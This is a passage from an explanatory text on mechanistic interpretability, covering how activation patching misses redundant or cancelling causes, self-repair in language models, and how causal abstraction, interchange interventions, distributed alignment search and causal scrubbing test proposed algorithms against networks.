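The very low scores are less impressive than they look, because circuits with under 1 per cent of the connections make up only 1 per cent of the range of circuit sizes. A method could score 0.01 even if those circuits recovered nothing, yet they are the ones a person could hope to understand.

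Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, so they could check the methods against it. The best method, a form of integrated gradients, ranked the real connections above the others with an AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance), which is accurate enough to narrow down the candidates but not to identify the circuit reliably.

Exact patching of every connection did surprisingly badly on this test, with an AUROC of 0.28. On the ordinary indirect-object task, where lower scores are better, it did very well in GPT-2 small (0.02) but poorly in Qwen-2.5-0.5B (0.49), where integrated gradients scored 0.02 or better. Exact patching is so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples, which may partly explain the poor results. It also measures each connection separately, and those measurements may not predict what happens when many connections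 change at once. The larger models would have required too much compute to test this way.

A follow-up competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), brought further improvements. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked well. Finding out what the located components do is harder to automate. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), that step still depends largely on human analysis, as it did when Wang and colleagues identified the Name Movers.

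## Which causes does activation patching miss?

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small by removing the Name Movers and checking which other heads then had an effect. A search that patches one head at a time in an otherwise intact network could easily have missed them. Mueller argues that such omissions follow from Lewis's counterfactual test, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have occurred without it, so a component fails the test if another would have produced the effect in its place.

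### When either of two components is enough

Philosophers illustrate the problem with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so by the counterfactual test neither rock broke it. An effect with several causes, each sufficient by itself, is *overdetermined*.

The equivalent in a network is the OR gate from the previous section, where either of two components, A₁ or A₂, is enough to produce the output. Both look irrelevant when we remove them one at a time, but removing the pair destroys the output. A milder form of this happens whenever an output levels off. Suppose two neurons each add 0.9 to a value that cannot exceed 1. Removing either lowers the value from 1 to 0.9, and removing both lowers it to 0. A search that keeps only components with an effect of at least 0.2 will discard both.

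*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes different ways that search methods fail on OR gates. Some methods remove components one at a time and leave out those that don't seem to matter. Such a method drops A₁, which makes A₂ essential, so it keeps A₂. The resulting circuit works but contains only half of the mechanism, and the search order determines which half. Attribution patching finds neither component, because a slight change in either activation doesn't affect the output.

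When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had shown two simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. The effects of similar components usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. Researchers already knew of a related arrangement, *preemption*, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Backup heads are like Billy's rock. They are easier to find than fully redundant causes because an experimenter who has found the active component can remove it and look for whatever takes over.

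Mueller cautions against accepting a few missed components in exchange for a fast search, because the missed ones may not be a random sample. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will keep missing the same kinds.

### Two links that don't make a chain

Mueller's other problem concerns how effects combine. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to conclude that the boulder saved the hiker's life, because the hiker would have survived without it.

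Activation patching can miss a cause whose effects cancel. Let B = A and C = B − A, with A starting at 0. If we set A to 1, B rises to 1 but C stays at 0, because A's direct effect on C cancels its effect through B. If we instead keep A at 0 and set B to 1, C rises to 1. So A affects B and B affects C, but A has no measurable effect on C.

Researchers who assemble a circuit edge by edge would draw A → B → C. Each arrow is correct, but a reader will probably conclude, wrongly, that changing A changes C. Keeping only the components that affect the final answer would prevent this misreading, but it would also delete A, and the circuit would no longer explain where B gets its value.

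Mueller found an example in a circuit that Marks and colleagues had published for Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model. The circuit continues numbered lists and contained a sparse-autoencoder feature for "next item in the sequence" that had no inputs. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. The new circuit showed how the feature arises. The first layer detects particular numbers, the second detects lists of numbers, and the third detects increasing sequences. The new circuit also contained features for citation brackets, probably because the sample texts had many citations. Including every local influence would soon make a circuit too large to read.

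The chain from A through B to C does hold if B is a bottleneck, meaning that all of A's influence on C passes through B and A can set B to any of its values. A single neuron or head is rarely a bottleneck, since the residual stream carries information around it. Unless someone has checked that the middle component is a bottleneck, an arrow in a circuit diagram supports a claim only about the two components it joins.

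### Self-repair

When an experimenter removes a component, later components often offset the loss by changing their output. Researchers call this *self-repair*, and they measure it by comparing an attention head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit with the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but the logit falls by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3.

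McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed a layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score but now lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training and that Wang and colleagues had suspected of producing backup heads.

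Self-repair is less consistent for single heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads from several models on ordinary text. The rest of the model made up for almost none of the missing head's contribution on some tokens, but for more than all of it on others, so that removing the head raised the right answer's logit.

Some of the repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions grow slightly. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head increases the other contributions by 2 per cent. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the drop is 0.21 instead of 0.5,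 although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Self-repair is probably not a serious problem for circuit searches. A search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that even greatly underestimating their importance seldom changes the result. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

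This reassurance doesn't cover every task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads had been compensating for part of the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task to two heads that normally push against the right name and push less once the Name Movers are removed.

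The word "repair" suggests that something switches on when a part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think this is mostly an illusion produced by removing things outright. They studied four models that judge statements true or false, in each of which one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the verdict. They turned the true/false signal in those neurons down in steps, and at each step measured the contribution of 81 later directions in the activations. An emergency backup should do nothing new until the signal is nearly gone and then jump. For 68 of the 81, the contribution instead followed a straight line:

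contribution = baseline + γ · dose

The dose is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. If the baseline is 0.5 and γ is −2, the component contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 in a normal run and 0.5 when the signal is absent. Someone who compares only those two runs sees the component change from harmful to helpful, even though its baseline and γ are the same in both.

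The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so other components may behave differently. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the tasks and measures differ. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL led to a repair of 0.97 logits. Components not known to suppress the answer supplied 0.51 of it. The 0.51 is a sum over much of the network, so it could include both counterweights and true backups.

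With either mechanism, someone who removes one component at a time will underestimate what that component was doing, and the components that compensate will look idle or harmful in the intact network.

### The same head, ranked first or twelfth

Redundancy and self-repair are both forms of *interaction*, which means that one component's effect depends on the state of others. Restoring a site and breaking it can therefore give different results, as the previous section described for AND and OR arrangements. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the difference as a quantity worth measuring:

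interaction = effect of breaking the site − effect of restoring it

The interaction can be large, as one Name Mover head in GPT-2 small shows. Restoring this head in a run on the contrasting prompt raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of all 144 heads. Breaking it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth largest effect. The interaction is therefore 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. Most researchers search by breaking sites, so they would see only the smaller effect.

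Searching only by restoring heads would miss others in the circuit. Nine of its heads help detect the repeated name. All nine ranked among the top 26 heads when Vaidyanathan and colleagues broke them one at a time, but only one did when they were restored one at a time. This is because these heads' output is useful only if later heads are also processing the repetition.

Interactions also affect whole circuits. Removing the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit push the model towards the correct name when the circuit is working and towards the wrong name when it isn't. Testing them in one condition doesn't reveal their effect in the other, so the damage from removing a circuit isn't a fixed measure of its importance.

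The size of the interactions depends partly on the contrasting prompt. The rankings from breaking and restoring had a correlation of 0.92 (1 means the same order) when the contrasting prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. The more similar two prompts are, the less their activations differ, and the less components can affect each other's contributions.

### Two hypotheses that agree on every single patch

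When researchers explain a circuit, they usually assume that a component's measured effect stays the same when other components change. For example, if patching head B moves the logit difference by 0.5, they assume that B would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head A. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one site at a time generally can't test this assumption.

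In the smallest case, A feeds B by the rule b = a, and the clean value of a is 0, so b is also 0 in the clean run. Take two hypotheses about the output:

- Hypothesis 1: y = a + b
- Hypothesis 2: y = a + b + a(b − a)

The extra term in hypothesis 2 is an interaction, because it makes B's effect depend on A. The hypotheses predict the following outputs:

| Experiment | a | b | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
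|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No single-site patch can distinguish them, whatever value we insert. If we patch B, a stays at 0 and the extra term is zero. If we patch A, B recomputes to the same value, so b − a is zero. We need a run in which A has changed but B has not. Holding B at its clean value while patching A, known as *clamping*, gives us a = 1 and b = 0. A *joint patch*, which sets both sites, can produce this combination and many others.

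Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single-site patching leaves undetermined when all connections between sites are straight lines. A cubic hypothesis about two sites has ten terms (1, a, b, a², ab and so on, up to the third degree). Single-site patches test it along two lines that meet at the clean point. A cubic has four coefficients along each line, so the data determine at most 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the ten coefficients and leave 30 per cent open. With five sites there are 56 terms, and the data determine only 5 × 4 − 4 = 16, which leaves 71.4 per cent open. Larger circuits therefore need joint patches more than small ones do.

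Single-site patching can detect more interactions when connections are nonlinear, as they are in real networks. Through an idealised softmax, the function that attention uses to turn scores into weights, it misses no polynomial interaction. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, it never completely missed a cubic term, but it often barely detected the interaction predicted from the connection. In 171 of those runs, that interaction's mean square was more than ten times as large under joint patching. The runs tested how well each method could detect such an interaction, not whether the networks contain one.

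### Does a head's effect carry over?

To find out whether an interaction exists, Kadu and colleagues run the missing experiments. Write Y(u, v) for the output with A set to u and B set to v, and 0 for a site's clean output. The *four-point transport contrast* is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

The first two terms give B's effect after A has changed, and the last two subtract its effect while A is clean. If B's effect is the same in both cases, T is zero. For u = v = 1 in the small example, hypothesis 1 gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and hypothesis 2 gives 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1.

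They applied this to the edge from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers in the indirect-object circuit. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. Individual combinations of values had larger effects, with a median worst case of 17.4 per cent. A preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates.

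Kadu and colleagues nevertheless call the result exploratory because they chose the analysis after seeing the first data. The repetition also required a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task, but that comparison remained unresolved because most contrasts for those heads were too close to the computer's rounding error to measure reliably.

The experiment also leaves out the main way these heads are supposed to interact. S-Inhibition heads change what the Name Movers attend to and therefore what they output. Because the contrast fixes the Name Mover's output, it tests only whether the later part of the network adds the two heads' outputs together. The small result is therefore compatible with the large interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found between one Name Mover and the entire rest of the network.

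Kadu and colleagues tried to estimate the missing points by fitting a cubic to single-site data. Its predictions of T were typically off by 7.45 logits, while a guess of zero would have been off by 0.010.

### What the remedies cost

For a pair of sites that someone already suspects, the transport contrast needs only two more runs for each combination of values, one with a joint patch and one with B clamped. The joint patches should cover the same range of values as the single-site ones. When Kadu and colleagues let only the single-site patches go beyond the values found in real prompts, joint patching also seemed to miss causes in 105 of the 185 runs. With matching ranges, the number fell to 9.

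Breaking and restoring every site finds both AND and OR arrangements, but roughly doubles the compute a search needs. Chen and colleagues use the overlap between the two searches to sort the results. Edges that only breaking finds belong to AND gates, edges that only restoring finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find make separate, additive contributions. If one search is more permissive than the other, some additive edges will end up in the wrong group.

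Gong and colleagues prove that measuring individual components in an intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that does nothing. To find backups, their method removes a known set of components, then ranks every other head by how much more its removal matters than it did in the intact network. This takes two runs per head and prompt, plus two reference runs. On the indirect-object task, it ranked the known backup heads above the others with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network.

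The method has to start from the right set of heads, though. When Gong and colleagues started from other trios whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Across a wider range of head groups and prompts, the method's ranking correlated only weakly with the repair each head actually provided (0.12 on average). The method is good for completing a circuit that researchers already understand well, but there is much less evidence that it helps them explore an unfamiliar one.

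Several contrasting prompts can separate components that do the same job on one kind of input. In Mueller's example, one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political ones. Both may help predict a country's name, and only more varied text would reveal the difference. The choice of contrast also matters for the indirect-object circuit. Swapping the two names keeps interactions small, but both prompts then contain a repeated name, so four heads that help detect the repetition drop out of the top 26. Each additional contrast requires repeating the whole search.

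None of these remedies is guaranteed to find every cause. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations could guarantee that, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with their size. The attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. In larger models, researchers can therefore test combinations only after another method, or a good guess, has narrowed the candidates to a few.

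## How can a proposed algorithm be tested against the network?

Patching finds sites that affect the network's output, but researchers then have to work out what each site does. They can also start with an algorithm that the network might be following and check whether intervening on the network has the effects the algorithm predicts. If every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

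In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) compare this to using a few large-scale quantities to explain the weather or an economy, which have countless small parts. Networks are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can measure and change every small part exactly.

### Adding three numbers

The algorithm takes the form of a small causal model, a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third:

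P = x + y,  output = P + z

The researchers then choose a site that might hold P and test it with an *interchange intervention*, which needs two inputs. Here the *base* input is (1, 2, 3) and the *source* input is (4, 5, 9).

1. Run the algorithm on the source, which gives P = 4 + 5 = 9. Then run it on the base with P set to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
2. Make the same change in the network by patching the site's activation from the source into a run on the base.
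3. Compare the two outputs. If the network also gives 12, the hypothesis passes for this pair.

What the algorithm adds to ordinary activation patching is an exact prediction. If the site holds y + z instead, the output should be 1 + 14 = 15. Other contents lead to other predictions:

| What the site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
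| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 12 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 15 | 11 |
| y + z | 15 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 18 | 13 |

The first source distinguishes x + y from y + z, but not from z alone. Geiger and colleagues introduced the method with this example in 2021, using (4, 5, 6) as the source, for which the predicted output is 12 under both x + y and y + z. The source (2, 4, 7) gives a different output in each of the eight cases, so one well-chosen pair can be more informative than many badly chosen ones.

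No choice of inputs lets the swap distinguish a site that holds the sum of x and y from one that holds x and y separately for the network to add later. In the second case, the swap transfers both numbers, so the output is the same as if the site held their sum.

### Finding the step that goes wrong

The same test can compare a correct algorithm with a faulty one. Suppose y was always x + 1 in the training data, so the network could learn to compute P as 2x + 1 without using y. Both (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9) fit that pattern, so the correct and faulty algorithms both predict 12 after the swap. If the source is (4, 7, 9) instead, the correct algorithm predicts 11 + 3 = 14 and the faulty one predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

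We don't need a swap to discover this fault, because an ordinary run on (4, 7, 9) gives 18 instead of 20. But at least two algorithms make that mistake:

- **Never computed:** P = 2x + 1, output = P + z
- **Computed, then overridden:** P = x + y, output = P + z − (y − x − 1)

The second algorithm adds x and y correctly, and a later step then cancels the part of the sum that doesn't fit the pattern. The two algorithms give the same output for every input, so no input test can distinguish them, but a swap from (4, 7, 9) into (1, 2, 3) can. In the first algorithm, the site holds 9 and the output is 12. In the second, the site holds 11 and the output is 14, because the base fits the pattern and the later step subtracts nothing.

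Swaps like this could also help explain Gemma's randomNum error, but someone would first have to write an algorithm for each of the two possible explanations and find a site to test.

### Scoring partial agreement

Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

IIA = (1 / N) · Σ 1[ network(b, site ← s) = algorithm(b, variable ← s) ]

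The sum runs over N pairs of a base b and a source s. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example of a network that always answers correctly but fails some swaps. It computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q,  h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

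and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. Only p = q = 1 achieves this, with a sum of 1.05. The proposed algorithm has one variable for p, matched to h₁, and one for q, matched to h₂.

Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 0. If we give the algorithm's first variable its source value, both variables are true and so is the output. When we make the same swap in the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the output is "false". Each unit depends on both inputs, so swapping h₁ doesn't transfer all the information about p.

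The network's output matches the algorithm's prediction on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, so the IIA is 81.25 per cent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm predicts "false" for 24 of the swaps, and a network that always output "false" would score 75 per cent. On the 8 swaps where the algorithm predicts "true", the network's output matches only twice.

### Phrase by phrase through a sentence pair

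In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to the BERT model they had trained on sentence pairs full of quantifiers and negations. The rules that generated the dataset's right answers form a tree, which compares matching words in the two sentences first, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. The researchers tested one step of the tree at a time, such as the one that works out how the two object phrases are related.

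In a simplified example of such a swap, the base is "Some baker eats rye bread" / "Some baker eats bread", and the source is "No baker eats bread" / "No baker eats rye bread". The answer to both is "entailment". The object phrase goes from narrow to broad in the base and from broad to narrow in the source. If we give the base the source's relation, the network should treat it as "Some baker eats bread" / "Some baker eats rye bread" and change its answer to "neutral". A network that only copied the source's answer would still output "entailment".

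The researchers took 1,000 examples that the model answered correctly and tried all million ordered pairs at each candidate site. They looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, agreed with the algorithm, rather than taking an average. In BERT, they found a sizeable set for almost every step of the tree. The best site for the object phrases was in the fourth layer, at the first sentence's adjective. The sets were much smaller in an LSTM, an older type of network, which got only 46 per cent of the test pairs right.

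The comparison with the LSTM is good evidence that BERT had learned part of the tree. The size of a set is weaker evidence, because many swaps don't change the algorithm's answer, and a site that the network ignores passes all of those. Geiger and colleagues required only one swap in each set to change the answer.

### Looking along directions instead of at neurons

In the network for "p and q", neither unit held exactly one input. Networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons and use each neuron for several purposes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for directions in the activations instead of individual neurons.

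Their example is another network for "p and q", with the units

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q,  h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and the output "true" when the sum is greater than 1.8. The units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we copy h₁ from p = q = 1 into a run with p = 0, q = 1, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false" where the algorithm predicts "true". But if we first rotate both pairs of activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p. Swapping that coordinate and undoing the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, and the output is "true". With the right rotation, this network matches the algorithm on every swap.

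In a large network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Start with a random matrix R, whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1.
2. Run the base and the source and record their activations at the site, h_base and h_source.
3. Replace the base's activation with h_base + Rᵀ(R·h_source − R·h_base). This gives it the source's values along the k directions and changes nothing else.
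4. Adjust R to make the algorithm's predicted output more likely, and repeat with other pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

DAS optimises the quantity that researchers later report, so they have to measure it on new pairs. A swap may still work through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs, a problem that *Parasite Features* (2026) and a later section discuss. The restriction to rotations also matters because the test becomes trivial if any function can serve as the alignment map, as the next section explains.

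Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on two tasks. In the first, a small network received four items w, x, y and z and had to judge whether "w = x" and "y = z" were both true or both false. In the second, a language model compared two sentences that differed in one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The algorithm for this task has a variable for whether the first word entails the second. DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent on both.

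The two perfect scores had different explanations. In the second task, the researchers could split the supposed entailment variable into two parts, one for each word. The site held the two words separately, and the network compared them later. A site that holds x and y can likewise be mistaken for one that holds x + y. In the first task, the researchers couldn't split "w = x" into w and x, so that network had already computed the relation by that point.

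Researchers still use DAS on language models. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year.

### Four ways to check a price

The first test of this kind on a large general-purpose model was Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and an amount, such as 3.50, and Alpaca had to answer "yes" if the amount was in the range and "no" otherwise. The researchers wrote four algorithms, all of which always give the right answer. They differ in what they work out on the way:

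| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower bound first | is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| both bounds | is it above the lower bound? is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| midpoint | the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| whole range | the two bounds together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

A swap can distinguish the proposed algorithms. Suppose the base has a range of 3 to 8 and an amount of 2, so its answer is "no", and the source has a range of 4 to 9 and an amount of 5. If the site holds the result of the lower-bound check, the swap transfers "above the lower bound". Because 2 is below the base's upper bound of 8, the answer should become "yes". If the site holds the whole range, Alpaca will compare 2 with the range 4 to 9 and still answer "no". The midpoint algorithm also predicts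 "no", because 2 is 4.5 away from the source's midpoint of 6.5 and the base's range extends only 2.5 on each side of its midpoint.

Alpaca got 85 per cent of the ordinary prompts right, so the first two algorithms matched its behaviour about as well as a flawless algorithm could be expected to. An IIA can be slightly higher than the task accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error. The second algorithm only adds a variable to the first, so the two are compatible. The test is evidence that Alpaca checks the bounds rather than using either of the other two methods, but it can't rule out an untested fifth method.

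The search was very flexible. The rotation matrix had 16.8 million entries, and Wu and colleagues reported the best of three runs at the best site. To see how well the search scores when there is no algorithm to find, they ran it on a network of the same design with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The IIA still reached 0.69 at some tokens, about the same as always guessing the most common answer (0.66). The scores of 0.70 and 0.72 in the table are therefore weak evidence for the last two algorithms.

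The results were clearer on new prompts, where the rotation found in the random network scored zero. In Alpaca, a rotation learned with the range 5.49 to 8.49 worked equally well for 2.51 to 5.51, with an IIA of 0.95. Adding irrelevant text before the question, or replacing "yes" and "no" with "True" and "False", lowered the IIA only to 0.83.

The study reveals less about Alpaca's mistakes. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA for the algorithm with both bounds was still 0.71, and the scores across sites had a correlation of 0.84 with the original ones. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it fails and narrowly misses the right answer. But they had excluded ranges narrower than 2.50 or wider than 7.50 because Alpaca made errors there. They point out that an algorithm could in principle reach an IIA of 1.00 on a flawed model if it reproduced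 the model's errors, but none of the four was meant to do so. To diagnose a fault, researchers have to build it into at least one of the algorithms they compare.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

An intermediate IIA can also mean that the network follows the algorithm on some inputs and does something else on others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 with perfect accuracy. They then used DAS to test which of the possible sums the network had computed by each layer.

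Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. Between those layers, no partial sum matched on all swaps. The sum x + y matched on more swaps than y + z or x + z, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use x, but not z, when it processes y. The hypothesis that the site holds x + y + z scored 100 per cent at every layer, even where the network hadn't added anything yet. Under this hypothesis, the swap should produce the source's answer, which happens whenever the site carries everything that affects the output. Its perfect score is therefore no evidence of the order of the steps.

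Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine algorithms. A combined model might add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is between 4 and 6, and leave the steps unspecified for larger x. They measure the model's faithfulness by its IIA and its *strength* by the share of inputs for which it specifies the steps. Leaving the steps unspecified for more inputs can always raise faithfulness, so each number is hard to interpret without the other.

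The procedure for building a combined model starts with running the swaps for all pairs of inputs and choosing a target IIA. For each algorithm, it collects inputs in order of how well their swaps work, for as long as the group's IIA stays at or above the target. It keeps the largest of these groups, removes its inputs and repeats the process with the rest. Any remaining inputs go to the hypothesis that makes no claim.

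Combined models explained more inputs than single algorithms when the researchers required an IIA of at least 90 per cent. The gain was largest on a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluated short logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". Single algorithms matched the network perfectly on at most half of the inputs, while one combination did so on 75 per cent and another on 88 per cent. The advantage disappeared when the required IIA was 80 per cent, because single algorithms already explained all the inputs.

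Some improvement was inevitable, since the procedure can choose whichever algorithm suits each input. The groups it finds are lists of inputs, without a rule such as "x is at most 3" that would explain why the network switches algorithms. The logic task has only 64 possible inputs, so none were left for checking the groups. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) continues this line of work by looking for the inputs on which an abstraction holds. The inputs on which the abstraction fails may be more useful for finding faults, because the network could be using a shortcut on them.

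### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes one step and leaves the rest of the network alone, so it can succeed even if the proposed algorithm omits something important. Redwood Research introduced *causal scrubbing* in 2022 to expose such omissions. The method simultaneously changes everything that shouldn't matter if the network uses the proposed algorithm, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

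Suppose again that a site holds x + y and the input is (1, 2, 3). We can then replace the site's activation with one from any other input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (2, 1, 8), and the output should stay at 6. If the site actually holds y + z, the activation from (2, 1, 8) will change the output to 1 + 9 = 10. Activations that play no part in the hypothesis can come from any input. The procedure starts at the output and works back towards the input, making a new random replacement at every step. In Redwood's experiments, testing one hypothesis involved mixing activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

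The researchers score the result on a scale where 100 per cent is the intact network's performance and 0 per cent is its performance when the right answers are shuffled:

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

*Loss* is the usual measure of error in training, and it is high when a model is confident and wrong.

Redwood Research tested a hypothesis about how a small transformer judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and that a third checks whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative. The model kept 88 per cent of its performance when the hypothesis also specified how the first two heads get their information, 84 per cent when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72 per cent when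 it did so for all three.

A hypothesis can recover 72 per cent of the performance by this measure and still do worse than a constant guess. The intact model's loss was almost zero, the shuffled loss was 4.30 and the scrubbed loss was 1.22. Because 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored the input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent would have a loss of only 0.57. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the model is very confident and each of its errors adds a lot to the loss.

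A second experiment tested *induction*, the tendency to continue "A B … A" with "B". The simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35 per cent of the performance. The researchers revised the account, for example by including matches on three consecutive tokens instead of one, and recovered 86 per cent. A test that only checked whether the known heads mattered could easily have missed how incomplete the first account was.

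Scrubbing also has limits. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can't test a replacement for which the data contain no suitable input. It may also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out a harmful component, because scrambling that component's output can improve the score. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* adds that the method can't distinguish hypotheses with the same inputs and outputs. A reply disagrees when the hypotheses specify their steps. If a network sorts a list by one method and the hypothesis describes the steps of another, scrubbing should destroy the network's performance. The reply seems right, since scrubbing does distinguish x + y from y + z in the addition example.

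One of the researchers later commented that the method's main contribution was negative, in that it showed existing explanations were bad. The group gave up interpretability research some months afterwards. Another commenter replied that explanations of very small networks, such as one for addition that wraps round like a clock, had done well on the same kind of test.

### What an IIA of 85 per cent means

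An IIA of 85 per cent means that the two outputs agreed on 85 per cent of the swaps chosen for the test, not that the network follows the algorithm 85 per cent of the time. How strong this evidence is depends first on the baseline, which is the score that a site with no relevant content would get. If the baseline is 50 per cent, as for the first two Alpaca algorithms, a score of 85 per cent is 70 per cent of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. If the baseline is 75 per cent, as for the network that computes "p and q", the same score is only 40 per cent of the way.

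Where the failures occur also matters. They may be scattered at random or include every input of one kind, such as all sentences with a negation. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the algorithm would misdescribe exactly the inputs on which the network fails. The score also compares only outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises IIA for otherwise ignoring the algorithm's variables and structure, and for requiring a complete algorithm before anyone has studied the network.

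According to Wu and colleagues, an IIA of 100 per cent would mean that the proposed causal structure is correct, though perhaps not the only correct one. A low IIA doesn't show that the structure is absent, because the network may store the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate.

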